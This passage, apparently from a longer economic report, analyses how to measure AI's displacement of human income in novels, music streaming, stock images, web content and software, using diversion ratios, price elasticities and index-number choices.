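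Chakrabarty and colleagues find that, among novels with no AI text that sold at least one copy, launch revenue per title fell in seven of eight genres between the 2023 and 2025 releases. This is dilution, and poorly selling AI books can't have lowered the average because the comparison excludes them.

Both findings can be true of the same author. Suppose a novelist used to publish two books a year that earned $5,000 each and now publishes three that earn $3,000 each. Output is up 50%, revenue per book is down 40%, and annual income is down from $10,000 to $9,000. The first study would record no displacement and the second a severe loss. Neither study tracks authors' total income, which would settle the question.

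Displacement includes lost sales, so revenue per book is the closer measure, provided that AI caused the fall in revenue per book. Some evidence suggests it did. Fantasy, supernatural and horror fiction, which AI reached last and least, was the only genre where revenue per book rose for books with no AI text, by 35%. But this is a single genre, and a surge in its popularity would produce the same result.

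The study also found that novels with no AI text held about 88% of the top-25 places in the genres and months with the least AI text, and about 63% in those with the most. Part of this drop would occur even if every book sold equally well, because AI-made novels would take more places as they became more common.

Reimers and Waldfogel found that among established authors, the more successful ones were less likely to use AI. Authors switching to AI would therefore tend to raise the average revenue of the remaining books with no AI text. This makes the fall in that average more convincing as evidence of dilution, since successful authors switching to AI could otherwise have caused it without anyone losing a sale.

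The most dramatic figures in the novels study are weaker evidence. By early 2026, the number of released books had grown 38-fold since the first quarter of 2023, the number selling in a quarter 19-fold, and quarterly revenue 8.9-fold, so revenue per selling book had fallen by about 54%. But the sample starts empty in January 2023, so 13 quarters of releases at a constant pace would have made the catalogue 13 times its first-quarter size even without AI. The first quarter also contained only new books, while later quarters include many that are past their best months for sales. Comparing launch windows avoids both problems.

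Reimers and Waldfogel, by contrast, find that the readership of the average human-written book has stayed roughly constant. The difference may come from the markets studied. Their sample includes every kind of ebook, while the novels study covers self-published genre fiction, where AI-made books are close substitutes and many readers use Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's subscription service, which lets them choose from a shared pool of books. The lead in sales share that novels with no AI text hold over those with substantial AI text was 8.5 percentage points smaller in genres where more titles belong to the service. The difference may also come from the measure, since a book can keep its readers but earn less if its price falls.

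AI's share of sales also differs from human authors' loss, because some of the revenue from AI-assisted novels goes to people who were already writing. Of 385 authors who kept releasing novels with substantial AI text after their first, 287 increased their monthly output. When an author writes the next book with a model, its revenue is counted as AI revenue instead of human revenue, but the author still gets paid. To estimate displacement, a researcher would need to subtract the income that existing authors earn from AI-assisted work.

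### Music streams, fraud and recommendations

AI's share of daily uploads to Deezer rose from about 10% in January 2025 to 18% that April, 34% in November and 44% in April 2026 (The Next Web, 2026). Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) reports about 90,000 AI tracks a day in June. These made up more than half of uploads only on peak days, so the average share may have been below half.

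Detection errors have little effect on the estimate that AI music makes up 1–3% of streams, since Deezer says its detector wrongly flags fewer than one human-made track in 10,000. The width of the range matters more, because AI's share could triple from 1% to 3% and still fall within it. Tracking the trend would require a single figure for each quarter.

Deezer's fraud rate for AI streams in 2025, up to 85%, compares with 8% across its whole catalogue. Applying both rates to each end of the range gives AI's share of the streams that earn money:

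| | AI has 1% of streams | AI has 3% of streams |
|---|---|---|
| AI streams judged fraudulent, as a share of all streams | 0.85% | 2.55% |
| AI streams that earn royalties, as a share of all streams | 0.15% | 0.45% |
| AI's share of the streams that earn royalties | 0.16% | 0.49% |
| AI's share of all fraudulent streams | 11% | 32% |

These figures are approximate, because the fraud rates are for 2025, the stream shares are for 2026, and 85% is a maximum. They still show that AI music's share by count and its paid share differ by a factor of at least 100, and that AI tracks make up a much larger share of fraudulent streams than of all streams.

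Fraud matters to musicians because, under the pro rata model that Michigan Public describes, all artists share one pool of money. A paid stream of an AI track therefore takes money from other artists even if the listener would otherwise have played nothing. Unless AI music enlarges the pool by attracting new subscribers, its share of paid streams equals the share of the pool that other artists lose. If AI tracks had 3% of all streams, other artists would lose 3% of the pool on a pro rata service that caught no fraud, but less than 0.5% with Deezer's fraud filter. Deezer uses its own payment model, so its stream shares only approximate royalties.

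The low share also reflects the platform's own rules. Deezer says AI tracks get so few streams because it doesn't recommend them. If a third of genuine listening came from recommendations and AI tracks got none of it, a 0.3% share of all genuine streams would be a 0.45% share of the streams listeners chose for themselves. The effect of not recommending AI tracks could be larger, since people save recommended songs and play them again. Stream shares from such a service show how much AI earns under its rules, but can't show what listeners would choose without them.

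Deezer has said since July that it will take down AI tracks used for fraud and those that nobody has streamed for six months. Wendel adds that users will be able to exclude AI music from search results before the end of 2026. The takedowns will shrink AI's share of the catalogue without changing its share of uploads, and the search filter may lower its share of streams. Anyone comparing 2026 with 2027 would have to separate these effects from any shift in listeners' taste.

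### Reach and share of attention

A different statistic makes AI music look far more popular. Deezer (2026) reported that 57% of the roughly 53,000 people who joined from other streaming services in October 2026 had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. These newcomers may differ from Deezer's existing users, and they built their playlists on services with different rules.

The 57% measures reach, the share of people who have any contact with a product. Stream share measures how much of their attention the product gets. Reach rises quickly with the size of a playlist, because a longer one has more chances to contain an AI track. If a fraction p of saved tracks are AI-made and each person has saved n of them, then, with AI tracks spread at random:

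reach = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Solving for p shows how few AI tracks it takes to reach 57% of people:

| Tracks saved per person | AI's share of saved tracks |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.84% |
| 500 | 0.17% |
| 1,000 | 0.08% |

If people had 500 saved tracks each and AI tracks were spread at random, fewer than two saved tracks in 1,000 would need to be AI-made to reach 57%. The share would need to be higher because AI tracks are concentrated among people who seek them out. Even so, the 57% figure is consistent with AI music making up a tiny share of listening.

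Reach shows how many people would notice a labelling rule, and it can reveal early adoption that is too small to show up in revenue. In the accompanying Ipsos survey, 74% of music-streaming users thought their playlists had no fully AI-generated tracks. The survey covered different people from the new subscribers, so the two figures don't prove that any particular listener was wrong, but they suggest that many people have saved AI music without knowing it. The share of paid streams is still the better measure of income.

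Forecasts of AI's damage to creators' revenues are far larger than its current share of streams. A study by CISAC, an international body for authors' societies, and the consultancy PMP Strategy estimated that nearly 25% of creators' revenues, or as much as €4 billion, would be at risk by 2028. Deezer took part in the study and cites it in the same statement that calls the current effect on artists' royalties on its own service minimal. AI could cost musicians money outside streaming, for example if advertisers generate their own soundtracks, and a platform's stream share would not measure that loss. But a forecaster who expects a loss of that size needs to explain what would drive it, since AI's share of paid streams on Deezer is still under 0.5%.

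### Stock images and the sales AI replaced

Stock images give better evidence of how many AI sales replace human ones, because Goldberg and Lam could compare markets that admitted AI images with markets that didn't. In the markets that admitted them, the number of new images rose by about 4,900 a month, or 78%, while the number of new human-made images fell by about 800 a month, or 13%. AI must have added about 5,700 images a month, roughly half of all new images after the change.

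AI made half of the new images, while human production shrank by an eighth. The number of sellers working without AI fell more, by 23%, which suggests that those who left had been producing less than average.

Sales grew by 39%, half as fast as the number of images, so sales per new image fell by about 22%. Sales of human-made images fell, and assuming that both kinds of image sold at the same rate gives a rough estimate of the loss. For every 100 sales before the change, there would then be 139 afterwards, 68 of human-made images and 71 of AI images. Human sellers would have lost 32 sales, so about 45% of AI sales would have replaced human ones and the rest would have been new business. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, buyers chose AI images over human ones. If AI images sold at a higher rate, human sellers lost more than 32 of every 100 sales.

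The calculation gives a general rule for turning a value share into a loss:

sales lost by human sellers = AI's sales × share of those sales that replaced human ones

Economists call the second term a diversion ratio. It is close to 1 for a streaming service that divides a fixed pool, and about 0.45 in this rough calculation for images. If it were 0, AI would be serving only buyers nobody had served before. The book studies don't estimate this ratio, so AI's 20% share of recent novel sales can't yet be converted into a dollar figure for lost income.

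The diversion ratio is likely to vary within a market. Goldberg and Lam found that production in some niche subjects shifted almost completely to AI. Human sellers fared better with images of people, which need a legal release from the person shown. The researchers could see only whether an image had ever sold, not how many times, but they argue that most images sell at most once because buyers want pictures nobody else has used.

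Images that people share for free have no price, so attention has to serve as the weight. Kim, Jin and Lee used bookmarks to measure attention on the artwork site Pixiv. They found that uploads fell most among illustrators who drew characters from franchises, such as Pokémon, that AI images had entered most heavily. Highly exposed illustrators also began to avoid tags that AI images favored and to draw from a wider range of franchises. A site-wide average would understate the loss for artists in the franchises with the most AI images.

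### Web pages weighted by prominence

Web articles rarely have a price either, and few outsiders can see how many people read each one. Links offer a rough substitute, because well-linked sites tend to get more visitors. In the web study by Visokay and colleagues, AI text was on 27.5% of pages from the least-linked sites and 11.6% of pages from the most central ones. The odds of a page having AI text were about a third as high on the central sites.

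A researcher could estimate AI's share of attention by multiplying each group's AI share by its share of visits and adding the results. If the central sites got 80% of visits and the least-linked 20%, AI text would be on 14.8% of the pages people saw (0.8 × 11.6% + 0.2 × 27.5%), compared with 24% of all pages. This assumes that visitors to each site read its AI pages as often as its other pages. If they read them less, the true share would be lower. Search rankings could improve the weights by showing which articles people are likely to find, but, like Deezer's recommendations, they reflect a company's choices about what to promote.

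AI's share of pages or visits would miss readers who ask a chatbot instead of opening an article. Suppose a site used to get 1,000 visits a day, all to human-written articles, and 300 of those readers now get their answers from a chatbot. AI's share of the site's visits is still zero, although the site has lost 30% of its visits. Measuring that loss requires comparing the publisher's total visits over time with those of similar sites on subjects that chatbots handle less well.

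## Following software from code written to products used and bought

Researchers can measure AI's effect at more points in software than in books or music, because programmers' tools record most of the steps between writing code and publishing a product. Programmers write lines of code in files and save their changes as commits. They group commits into pull requests, which they use to ask colleagues to check the changes and merge them into a project. Periodically, they package the project as a release, a numbered version for people to install. Users and revenue come after that. AI's effect differs greatly between these steps, so a claim about AI in software is hard to interpret unless it specifies the step.

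### How the gain shrinks between code and release

Demirer and colleagues measured the effect of AI tools at six of these steps. They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for hosting software projects, and had Microsoft's records of who used its AI tools. They compared three generations of tools. Autocomplete suggests code as a programmer types. Interactive agents edit files and run tests while the programmer watches. Autonomous agents work on a task alone and return a finished pull request.

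The study uses a matched event study, which lines people up by the date they first used a tool and compares their output before and after. People often try a new tool at the start of a busy stretch, when they would have written more code anyway, so the study pairs each adopter with a developer who had been about as active over the previous 12 weeks and who opened a pull request on the matching date one year earlier. The partner comes from the year before because, by 2025, many programmers who seemed not to use AI were using it privately. The effect is the adopter's change in output minus the partner's, measured 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, when the first burst of experimenting is over.

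| Step | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | All three, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% | +1,630% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | +290% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | +180% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | +150% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | +50% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not measured | +30% |

The last column adds up the other three. Autocomplete raises commits by roughly 40%, interactive agents bring the gain to 140%, and autonomous agents bring it to 180%. For releases, the gain is only 30%.

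Busy periods probably don't explain these results. Demirer and colleagues ran the same test on two tools that don't use AI. They found that a paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits, and that Docker, which packages software so that it runs on any machine, raised them by 23%. Some of that increase may come from Docker making programmers faster, so by this test busy periods account for at most 23 of the 109 points for interactive agents.

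The percentages are averages across developers, so they don't measure growth in total output. Suppose one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another goes from 100 to 110. The average gain is 55%, but total commits rise by only 11%. Similarly, interactive agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers, who had averaged 0.4 commits a week, and by 62% among the most active quarter, who had averaged 20.7. Weighting each quarter's gain by its earlier commits gives a rise of about 70% in total commits, well short of the 109% average. The weighted figure is the better one for estimating how much more software the industry writes.

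The estimated 30% increase in releases covers only developers who had published a release in the 11 weeks before they adopted the tool, so it misses people who shipped their first product because AI made it possible. The table has no figure for autonomous agents because they can't publish a release. A release can also be a small update to an old program, so 30% more releases doesn't mean 30% more products.

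### What a share of code is a share of

Two honest claims about AI's share of code can differ widely, even when based on the same numbers, if they use different units. A developer who used to write 100 lines writes about 841 with an interactive agent, so 88% of the lines wouldn't exist without the agent. By the same arithmetic, the agent accounts for 52% of commits and 17% of releases. A company that says AI writes most of its code, without naming a unit, could mean something close to any of these figures.

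Daniotti et al. (2026), in *Science*, trained a classifier to distinguish human code from AI code and ran it on 5 million Python functions (self-contained blocks of code that do one job) from 2019 to 2024. Their human training examples were mostly functions from 2018, before capable AI models existed. To produce the AI examples, they had one model describe each human function in English and a second model write a new function from the description.

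By the end of 2024, AI was writing about 29% of the functions in US developers' code. Daniotti et al. note that this is close to what Microsoft and Amazon have claimed for their own coding. The agreement is only rough support, because the companies may be counting lines or accepted suggestions rather than functions. The 29% also predates the wide use of interactive agents, so it is a baseline rather than a current estimate.

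Daniotti et al. compared the same developers across quarters and found that going from no AI use to 29% was associated with 3.6% more commits. If functions grow at the same rate as commits, developers who used to write 100 functions would now produce 103.6. AI would write 29% of those, or 30, and people would write about 74. AI would then have replaced about 26 human-written functions and added fewer than 4, so roughly 88% of its output replaced human output. Experiments with coding tools find larger productivity gains, and the largest average that Daniotti et al. calculate from them, 15.7%, would lower the replaced share to about 53%.

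These diversion ratios are high, but they measure the share of code that AI writes, which is a kind of task share and not a share of pay.

The 3.6% is much smaller than the 36% that Demirer et al. found for autocomplete, although both count commits. Part of the gap comes from the averaging problem, since weighting the autocomplete gains by earlier activity gives about 23%. Demirer et al. also studied people who chose to use a tool, while Daniotti et al. studied everyone and inferred each person's AI use with a classifier, whose mistakes push the estimate down. Daniotti et al. found a gain of 6.2% for senior developers and one statistically indistinguishable from zero for early-career developers, even though newcomers used AI for more of their code (37%, against 27% for the most experienced).

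Daniotti et al. also estimate that the gain is worth $23–38 billion a year, which is 3.6% of the $637 billion to $1,063 billion that US employers spend annually on labor for coding tasks. If the gain applied only to Python, it would be worth $4–6 billion. Both estimates value the extra code at what people would charge to write it, whether or not anyone buys it.

### Why extra code adds so few releases

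Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gain with weak links, the idea that a chain of tasks can go no faster than its slowest parts. AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code, but people still have to check it, fit it into the project and decide what to ship. If the number of people doing this work stays the same, more code doesn't lead to much more finished software.

How much the slow parts matter depends on the elasticity of substitution, discussed earlier in the example of teachers who plan lessons faster but can't speed up classroom teaching. Demirer and colleagues estimate it at 0.25 between the output of one step and the human effort at the next. Because this is far below 1, the two are needed in nearly fixed proportions, and extra code is a poor substitute for a reviewer's work.

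Their model turns this into a rule for how a gain passes from one step to the next. Write A for the multiple by which output grows at one step, σ for the elasticity, and θ for how strongly the next step responds to small changes in what it receives. Then:

growth at the next step = [θ·A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

They chose θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3, because those values best fit the autocomplete results. Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28. Putting that in for A gives 1.54, or 54% more files. Putting 1.54 back in gives 30% more commits, and so on up the chain. The last column below does the same starting from an unlimited supply of code:

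| Step | Observed gain, autocomplete | Model's prediction | Prediction with unlimited code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files changed | 51% | 54% | 59% |
| Commits | 36% | 30% | 32% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 19% | 20% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 13% | 14% |
| Releases | 10% | 9% | 9% |

If the model is right, autocomplete in 2022 had already produced nearly all the extra releases that faster typing could. Help at a later step would increase releases much more. With the same values, a tool that only doubled the number of pull requests would raise releases by about 25%.

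The model is rough, and Demirer and colleagues treat its numbers as suggestive. It fits two values to five data points and assumes that people put the same effort into the later steps as before. But a programmer who types less has more time to review, so the real ceiling is probably higher than 9%. The steep drop after lines of code may also partly reflect agents' tendency to write longer code for the same job.

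Interactive agents have already passed that ceiling, with 20% more releases. The model predicts this if the agents also help with commits and pull requests, and it is the best reason to think that part of the gap is a lag. Newer AI models also seem to increase the gain. Among the earliest users of Claude Code, the effect on commits stabilized during the summer of 2025, then rose sharply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 that November. Autocomplete users in 2022, whose tool ran on the same model throughout, showed no such rise, so better models are a likelier cause than practice.

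Some of the gap may last, though. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) found that autonomous agents sped up only projects that hadn't used AI before, while code became more complex and set off more automatic warnings in every kind of project. Complex code takes longer to check and repair, so writing code faster now can delay later releases.

### From new apps to users and revenue

The number of new apps in Apple's App Store fell from a peak of about 890,000 in 2016 to 420,000 in 2022, according to estimates by the analytics firm Sensor Tower in The Star's *‘Vibecoded’ apps are flooding the App Store. Is that good for Apple?* (2026). After the arrival of "vibe coding", in which people describe a program and an AI tool writes it, new apps rose by 30% in 2025 to about 600,000, and doubled in the first half of 2026 to about 560,000.

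Downloads barely moved. They grew by 3% in 2025 and by 2% in the first half of 2026, to 17.6 billion.

The Information reported that the number of new App Store apps grew 84% in the first quarter of 2026, based on Sensor Tower's data. MacStories' *Coding Agents Are Reshaping the App Store* (2026) gives 60% growth in app releases for that quarter, based on data from Appfigures. Both figures are much higher than the 30% gain in releases that Demirer and colleagues estimated for individual developers. First-time app makers explain some of the difference. One, a software engineer in Chicago, spent seven weeks on a news app that made about $500 and then about a week on a photo app that made about $3,000.

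Other markets show the surge less clearly. Besides the App Store, Demirer and colleagues tracked three others:

- New apps on Google Play had fallen from over 120,000 a month in mid-2020 to about 42,000 in January 2025, and have since recovered to about 60,000.
- New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to about 13,000.
- SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, had no noticeable increase.

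The usage data covered the App Store, Google Play and Chrome. On each, the total ratings or downloads that a month's new apps received in their first three months stayed flat or fell.

Registries where programmers publish reusable packages of code provide another measure of supply. In *The Customer Is the Builder*, Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) found that annual growth in new Python packages slowed from 26% before ChatGPT to 1% in the two years after it, then returned to 23%, close to the old rate, once coding agents arrived in February 2025. Growth in new Rust packages went from 39% to 19% to 123% over the same periods. The last figure is well above the earlier rate, though spam and changes in registry rules could account for some of the increase.

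Demirer and colleagues conclude that the extra apps have done little for consumers, partly because the share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten early ratings rose from 79% to 86%. But the number of apps that reached ten ratings may still have grown. Sensor Tower's counts work out to about 43,000 new apps a month in early 2025 and 79,000 a year later. If 21% of the first group and 14% of the second reached ten ratings, the number that did so rose from about 9,000 a month to about 11,000. This estimate is rough because the two sources count apps somewhat differently. It suggests dilution, with more new apps finding a small audience while the total audience stays the same size. This fits the impression at MacStories, which reviews apps and hasn't seen the quality of those it receives drop much, although developers who write to reviewers are probably more serious than most.

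Flat total usage shows that the market for new apps didn't grow, not whether AI-made apps displaced human-made ones. If AI-made apps took a third of the downloads that human-made ones would have had, the total would be the same. Determining whether this happened would require a label for each app, like the AI labels on the 14,419 novels, and nobody has published a value-weighted AI share for apps.

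Later data suggest that limited demand will keep the gap from closing fully. Demirer and colleagues, whose sample ended in the spring of 2026, warned that users might need time to find the new apps. But worldwide app downloads rose by just 0.1% in the third quarter, according to Sensor Tower figures reported by 吳 (2026) in *AI應用顛覆App市場生態 ChatGPT躍全球營收冠軍、手遊面臨挑戰*. Better tools can clear a backlog in code review, but they don't give people more hours to spend on their phones. The gap between commits and releases will likely narrow as agents take on more of the later steps, but the gap between releases and total use probably won't.

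Spending inside apps rose by 4.4% in the same quarter, to $45 billion, while spending in generative AI apps rose by 103%. ChatGPT became the highest-earning app in the world for the first time, ahead of TikTok, and Anthropic's Claude was eighth. The most visible revenue from AI in app stores therefore goes to the companies that sell AI assistants. Revenue for the thousands of people using AI to make apps is much less visible, and in-app spending excludes some of it because many small apps carry advertisements instead of selling anything.

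### Building instead of buying

The chain from code to revenue assumes that someone makes software in order to sell or share it. Coding agents also let a company write a tool for its own use and stop paying a vendor. Malo and colleagues call the set of jobs for which this is worthwhile the software substitution frontier. They compare two totals over the life of a tool:

cost of buying = subscription + integration + administration + cost of being locked in

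cost of building = writing + checking + moving data + hosting + maintenance + expected cost of failures

Suppose a firm pays $20,000 a year for scheduling software and spends another $5,000 running it over three years, for a three-year total of $65,000. Its staff could use an agent to build a replacement for $2,000, including $500 of tokens. Checking the replacement and moving the data would cost $10,000, and hosting and maintenance would cost $24,000. A one-in-ten chance of a $50,000 failure adds an expected $5,000. Building would cost $41,000 in total, so the firm cancels the subscription. Convenience, control and trust can also influence such decisions in either direction.

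The vendor loses $60,000 over three years and the AI company gains $500. AI's share of the market's revenue is zero, as it was when a firm replaced a human-resources service with $10 of tokens. Its share by count is also zero, because no app store or package registry lists the new tool. The only sign of displacement is the sale the vendor didn't make. Writing the code was also the cheapest large item on the bill, so making it free would save the firm only $2,000. Checking and upkeep would still cost $34,000, so weak links limit building software in-house as well.

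National accounts are a poor way to track whether new code becomes products that people use and buy, because the US statistics value in-house software at what firms pay the developers who write it. A tool that existing staff build in spare hours adds nothing to the total. In-house software fell from 14.0% of US software investment in 2022 to 13.3% in 2025. The share for purchased packaged software is more informative, since canceled purchases would tend to lower it, and it rose from 46.3% to 49.6%. The remainder, mostly software that outside firms write to order, therefore fell from 39.7% to 37.1%. If coding agents are hurting any software sellers at this scale, contractors are more likely to be affected than makers of packaged products, but the shares alone don't explain the shift.

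Surveys can cover purchases that never took place. In a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries in May and June 2026, 32% reported that their organization had skipped at least one software purchase because its own staff could make the product or feature with coding agents. This figure measures reach, like the share of people with an AI song in their playlists, so it rises with the number of purchases an organization considers. If each organization considered 10 purchases and skipped each with the same probability, skipping 3.8% of them would produce the 32%. With 50 purchases, the rate would be 0.8%. The survey didn't cover how much money was involved or whether the tools worked.

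A survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, also suggests a modest effect. Of 13,338 respondents who build software in-house, 77% write small scripts and 63% make internal tools for their team, but only 18.6% said they were replacing a paid vendor. Stack Overflow's respondents are individual programmers, while McKinsey's answered for their organizations, so the gap between 18.6% and 32% isn't a trend.

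Customers can also stop buying a product by switching to a free alternative. Malo and colleagues picked 12 commercial products, including Photoshop, Notion and Grammarly, and found 575 open-source projects that seemed to do the same core job. A third of them dated from after February 2025. That count is an upper bound because some matches relied on keywords. The most striking example is the Craft suite, 12 programs that imitate products such as Photoshop, Word and Excel. In 12 days its developers made 11,760 commits and reached 2.6 million lines of code, and at least 61% of the commits credit an AI tool. The developers rate the typical program as about half ready for real work.

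Few of the alternatives have taken many users from the originals. On Homebrew, a tool for installing Mac software, AppFlowy has 2.4% as many installs as Notion, the product it imitates. Bruno, an alternative to the developer tool Postman, reached 54% as many installs as Postman, but Bruno is older than ChatGPT. Postman's installs also more than doubled between 2019 and 2026, so a paid product can keep growing while a free rival takes some of the customers it would otherwise have won.

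A vendor can also lose revenue without losing a customer. If the firm with the scheduling software tells its vendor that it could build a replacement, the vendor may cut the price from $20,000 to $12,000 to keep the contract. The vendor's income from the contract then falls by 40%, even though AI has made nothing and the firm uses the same product as before. For this reason, Malo and colleagues expect pressure on prices to come before cancellations. To detect it, a researcher would have to compare prices and renewal rates between vendors whose products are easy to copy and vendors whose customers depend on shared data, support or legal guarantees. Employment at software companies has not yet fallen much. US software publishers employed 652,900 people in August 2026, 1.7% below their peak in November 2022.

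## Allowing for falling prices and free use

When a software vendor cuts its price to keep a customer who could build a replacement with AI, the vendor loses income even though AI has earned no revenue. AI's share of revenue does not reflect that loss, and becomes less informative as AI gets cheaper. Suppose people sell 100 units of a service a year at $100 each. AI then takes over 80 of those units at $1 each, and people keep selling the other 20 at the old price. AI's share of revenue is then only about 4%, although people's income from the service has fallen by 80%.

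| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Units people sell | 100 | 20 |
| Units AI sells | 0 | 80 |
| Human income | $10,000 | $2,000 |
| AI revenue | $0 | $80 |
| Total spending | $10,000 | $2,080 |

Three figures describe the change, and they answer different questions:

- AI's share of current revenue is 3.8% ($80 of $2,080). This is how much of buyers' spending AI sellers receive, which is what their investors want to know.
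- AI's share at base-year prices is 80% ($8,000 of $10,000). This is how much of the work AI does, valued at what the work cost before AI.
- Human income has fallen by 80%. This is the displacement.

AI's revenue share can even shrink as AI's hold on the market gets stronger. If competition cuts the AI price from $1 to $0.10, the share drops from 3.8% to 0.4%. At $100, it would be 80%. People lose $8,000 in all three cases. The best argument against measuring displacement by value captured is that the result depends on how much of the savings AI sellers keep, which makes no difference to the people who lost the work.

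Base-year prices solve the problem here only because people's prices and the total number of units stayed the same. The match breaks if either changes:

| What happens | AI's share of revenue | AI's share at base-year prices | Fall in human income |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI sells 80 units at $1, people sell 20 at $100 | 3.8% | 80% | 80% |
| The low price also attracts 400 new orders, so AI sells 480 | 19% | 96% | 80% |
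| AI sells 40 units at $1, and people cut their price to $50 to keep the other 60 | 1.3% | 40% | 70% |

New orders make the base-year share too high, and price cuts by human sellers make it too low. A formula that allows for both is:

income people lose = AI's units × diversion ratio × old price + units people still sell × cut in their price

The diversion ratio is the share of AI sales that replaced human sales. It was roughly 45% in the stock-image market. If 80 of 480 AI units replaced human sales, the ratio is one sixth and the loss is $8,000. For the software vendor that kept its customer, the first term is zero and the second is the whole loss. The formula leaves out any growth human sellers would have had without AI, so a researcher still needs a comparison market.

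### How spending responds to a price cut

Whether AI's revenue grows or shrinks as it gets cheaper depends on the price elasticity of demand, written e here. It is roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. If e is constant and the price goes from p0 to p1, the number of units sold changes by the factor (p1/p0)^(−e). Multiplying by the change in price gives the change in spending:

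spending after / spending before = (p1/p0)^(1 − e)

For a 90% price cut, p1/p0 is 0.1:

| Elasticity e | Units sold | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as many | Falls by 68% |
| 1 | 10 times as many | Doesn't change |
| 1.5 | 32 times as many | Rises to 3.2 times its old level |

With an elasticity of 0.5, buyers get three times as much of the product and total spending falls by two thirds. Wills are probably like this, since people need few of them. Background research may be more like the last row, because cheap research is useful before almost any decision. The formula gives total spending but not who receives it. If AI makes all the extra units and most of the units people used to make, human income can fall sharply while spending triples.

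The best evidence on elasticities in AI concerns tokens. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) uses data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can reach hundreds of models through one connection. Several companies often sell access to the same open-source model, so the study could compare their prices and sales on the same day. A 1% lower price was associated with about 1.1% more tokens. At that elasticity, a 90% price cut would raise a company's revenue by about 29%.

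The whole market would respond less to a price cut than a single provider's sales do, because much of a cheap provider's growth comes from its rivals. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues conclude that a general price cut is unlikely to raise total spending on tokens in the short run. The estimate of 1.1 may itself be too high, since OpenRouter's own software sends some requests to cheaper providers automatically. Over several years the response could be much larger, as firms find new uses for cheap models. Demand for tokens also differs from demand for what people make with them, so to forecast spending on wills, a researcher needs to know how many more people will want a will at $0.50.

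### Which year's prices to use

Any value-weighted share has to use some set of prices. Suppose a town's lawyers write 100 wills at $100 each and handle 10 trials at $1,000 each, so each service brings in $10,000. AI then cuts the price of a will to $1, and people order 500, while the number and price of trials stay the same. Spending on wills falls to $500, and their weight falls from 50% to 4.8%, even though the lawyers write five times as many.

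Spending on a task shrinks when its price falls faster than its use grows, meaning its price elasticity of demand is below 1. When AI makes such tasks cheaper, they count for less and less at current prices, and an average across all tasks moves towards the ones AI hasn't affected.

The growth in the town's legal output depends on the choice of prices:

| Prices used | Calculation | Growth in output |
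|---|---|---|
| Base-year | $60,000 / $20,000 | 200% |
| Current | $10,500 / $10,100 | 4% |
| Geometric mean of the two results | √(3 × 1.04) | 77% |

The geometric mean is called a Fisher index. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the country's national accounts, calculates one for each pair of neighboring years and multiplies the results together to make a "chained" index. Chaining keeps the weights recent, so it suits measures of growth over long periods. But chaining tracks displacement poorly, because wills would have almost no weight from the second year on, and AI could take over the rest of them without changing the total much. Chained amounts for the parts of an economy also don't add up to the chained total, so dividing a part by the total doesn't give a true share.

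A better way to measure displacement is to value each unit at the price people charged in the last year before AI took it over, and to add up the losses over time. An earlier price would include losses caused by earlier technology. SemiAnalysis estimates that the price of a basic will had already fallen from $400 to $150 over 30 years, or about 3% a year, before AI brought it down to $0.50. If AI now writes 900 wills, valuing them at $400 gives a loss of $360,000, but lawyers could have earned only $135,000 from them when AI arrived.

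Changing weights can also distort the measured price of AI. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) covers traffic through a gateway that connects business applications to AI models. Between June and July 2026, token volume grew by 59%, spending grew by 37%, and the average price per token fell by 13.6%. The average fell because customers sent more work to cheap models. If they had kept June's mix, it would have stayed about flat. The average OpenAI token cost 42% less than in June, mainly because 85% of OpenAI's added volume went to the cheapest model in its GPT-5 family. This is the same composition trap, with models in place of workers. Putting the 13.6% into the demand formula would give an elasticity above 3, which would be meaningless because no seller had cut its price by that amount.

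### Output that official statistics miss

Governments calculate GDP from the national accounts, which record sales, wages and profits. SemiAnalysis calls AI work that these accounts miss or distort "dark output". Some of it replaces work that people used to sell. The rest is new work that nobody would have paid a person to do, such as a file on everyone attending tomorrow's meeting. This new work appears in the accounts only as the cost of the tokens.

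Services are especially vulnerable because they have no natural unit. Statisticians can count screws, but for legal services they mostly divide law firms' receipts by a price index. Suppose lawyers write 900 wills at $150 each and settle 100 disputes at $3,000 each, for receipts of $435,000. AI then writes the wills for a few hundred dollars of tokens. Lawyers' receipts fall to $300,000, and since the price of settling a dispute hasn't changed, the accounts show a 31% drop in legal output, even though clients have as many wills and settlements as before. If the price index followed the average fee, which rises from $435 to $3,000, the accounts would show a 90% drop in output and very high inflation.

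Work that moves in-house is different because total GDP usually stays the same. SemiAnalysis writes that GDP falls by $9,990 when a firm replaces a $10,000 human-resources service with $10 of tokens, but this is wrong for most business purchases. GDP adds up each business's sales minus what it buys from other businesses. The provider's contribution falls by $10,000, the client's rises by $9,990 because it sells as much as before and buys less, and the AI vendor adds the other $10. Wages and profits at the provider become profit at the client.

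A lower price does reduce GDP when the buyer is a household, because household purchases count as final spending. A family that pays $0.50 for a will instead of $150 reduces GDP by $149.50 unless it spends the savings on something else. So a researcher should use spending data to look for displacement in household services, and the split between wages and profits to look for displacement in business services.

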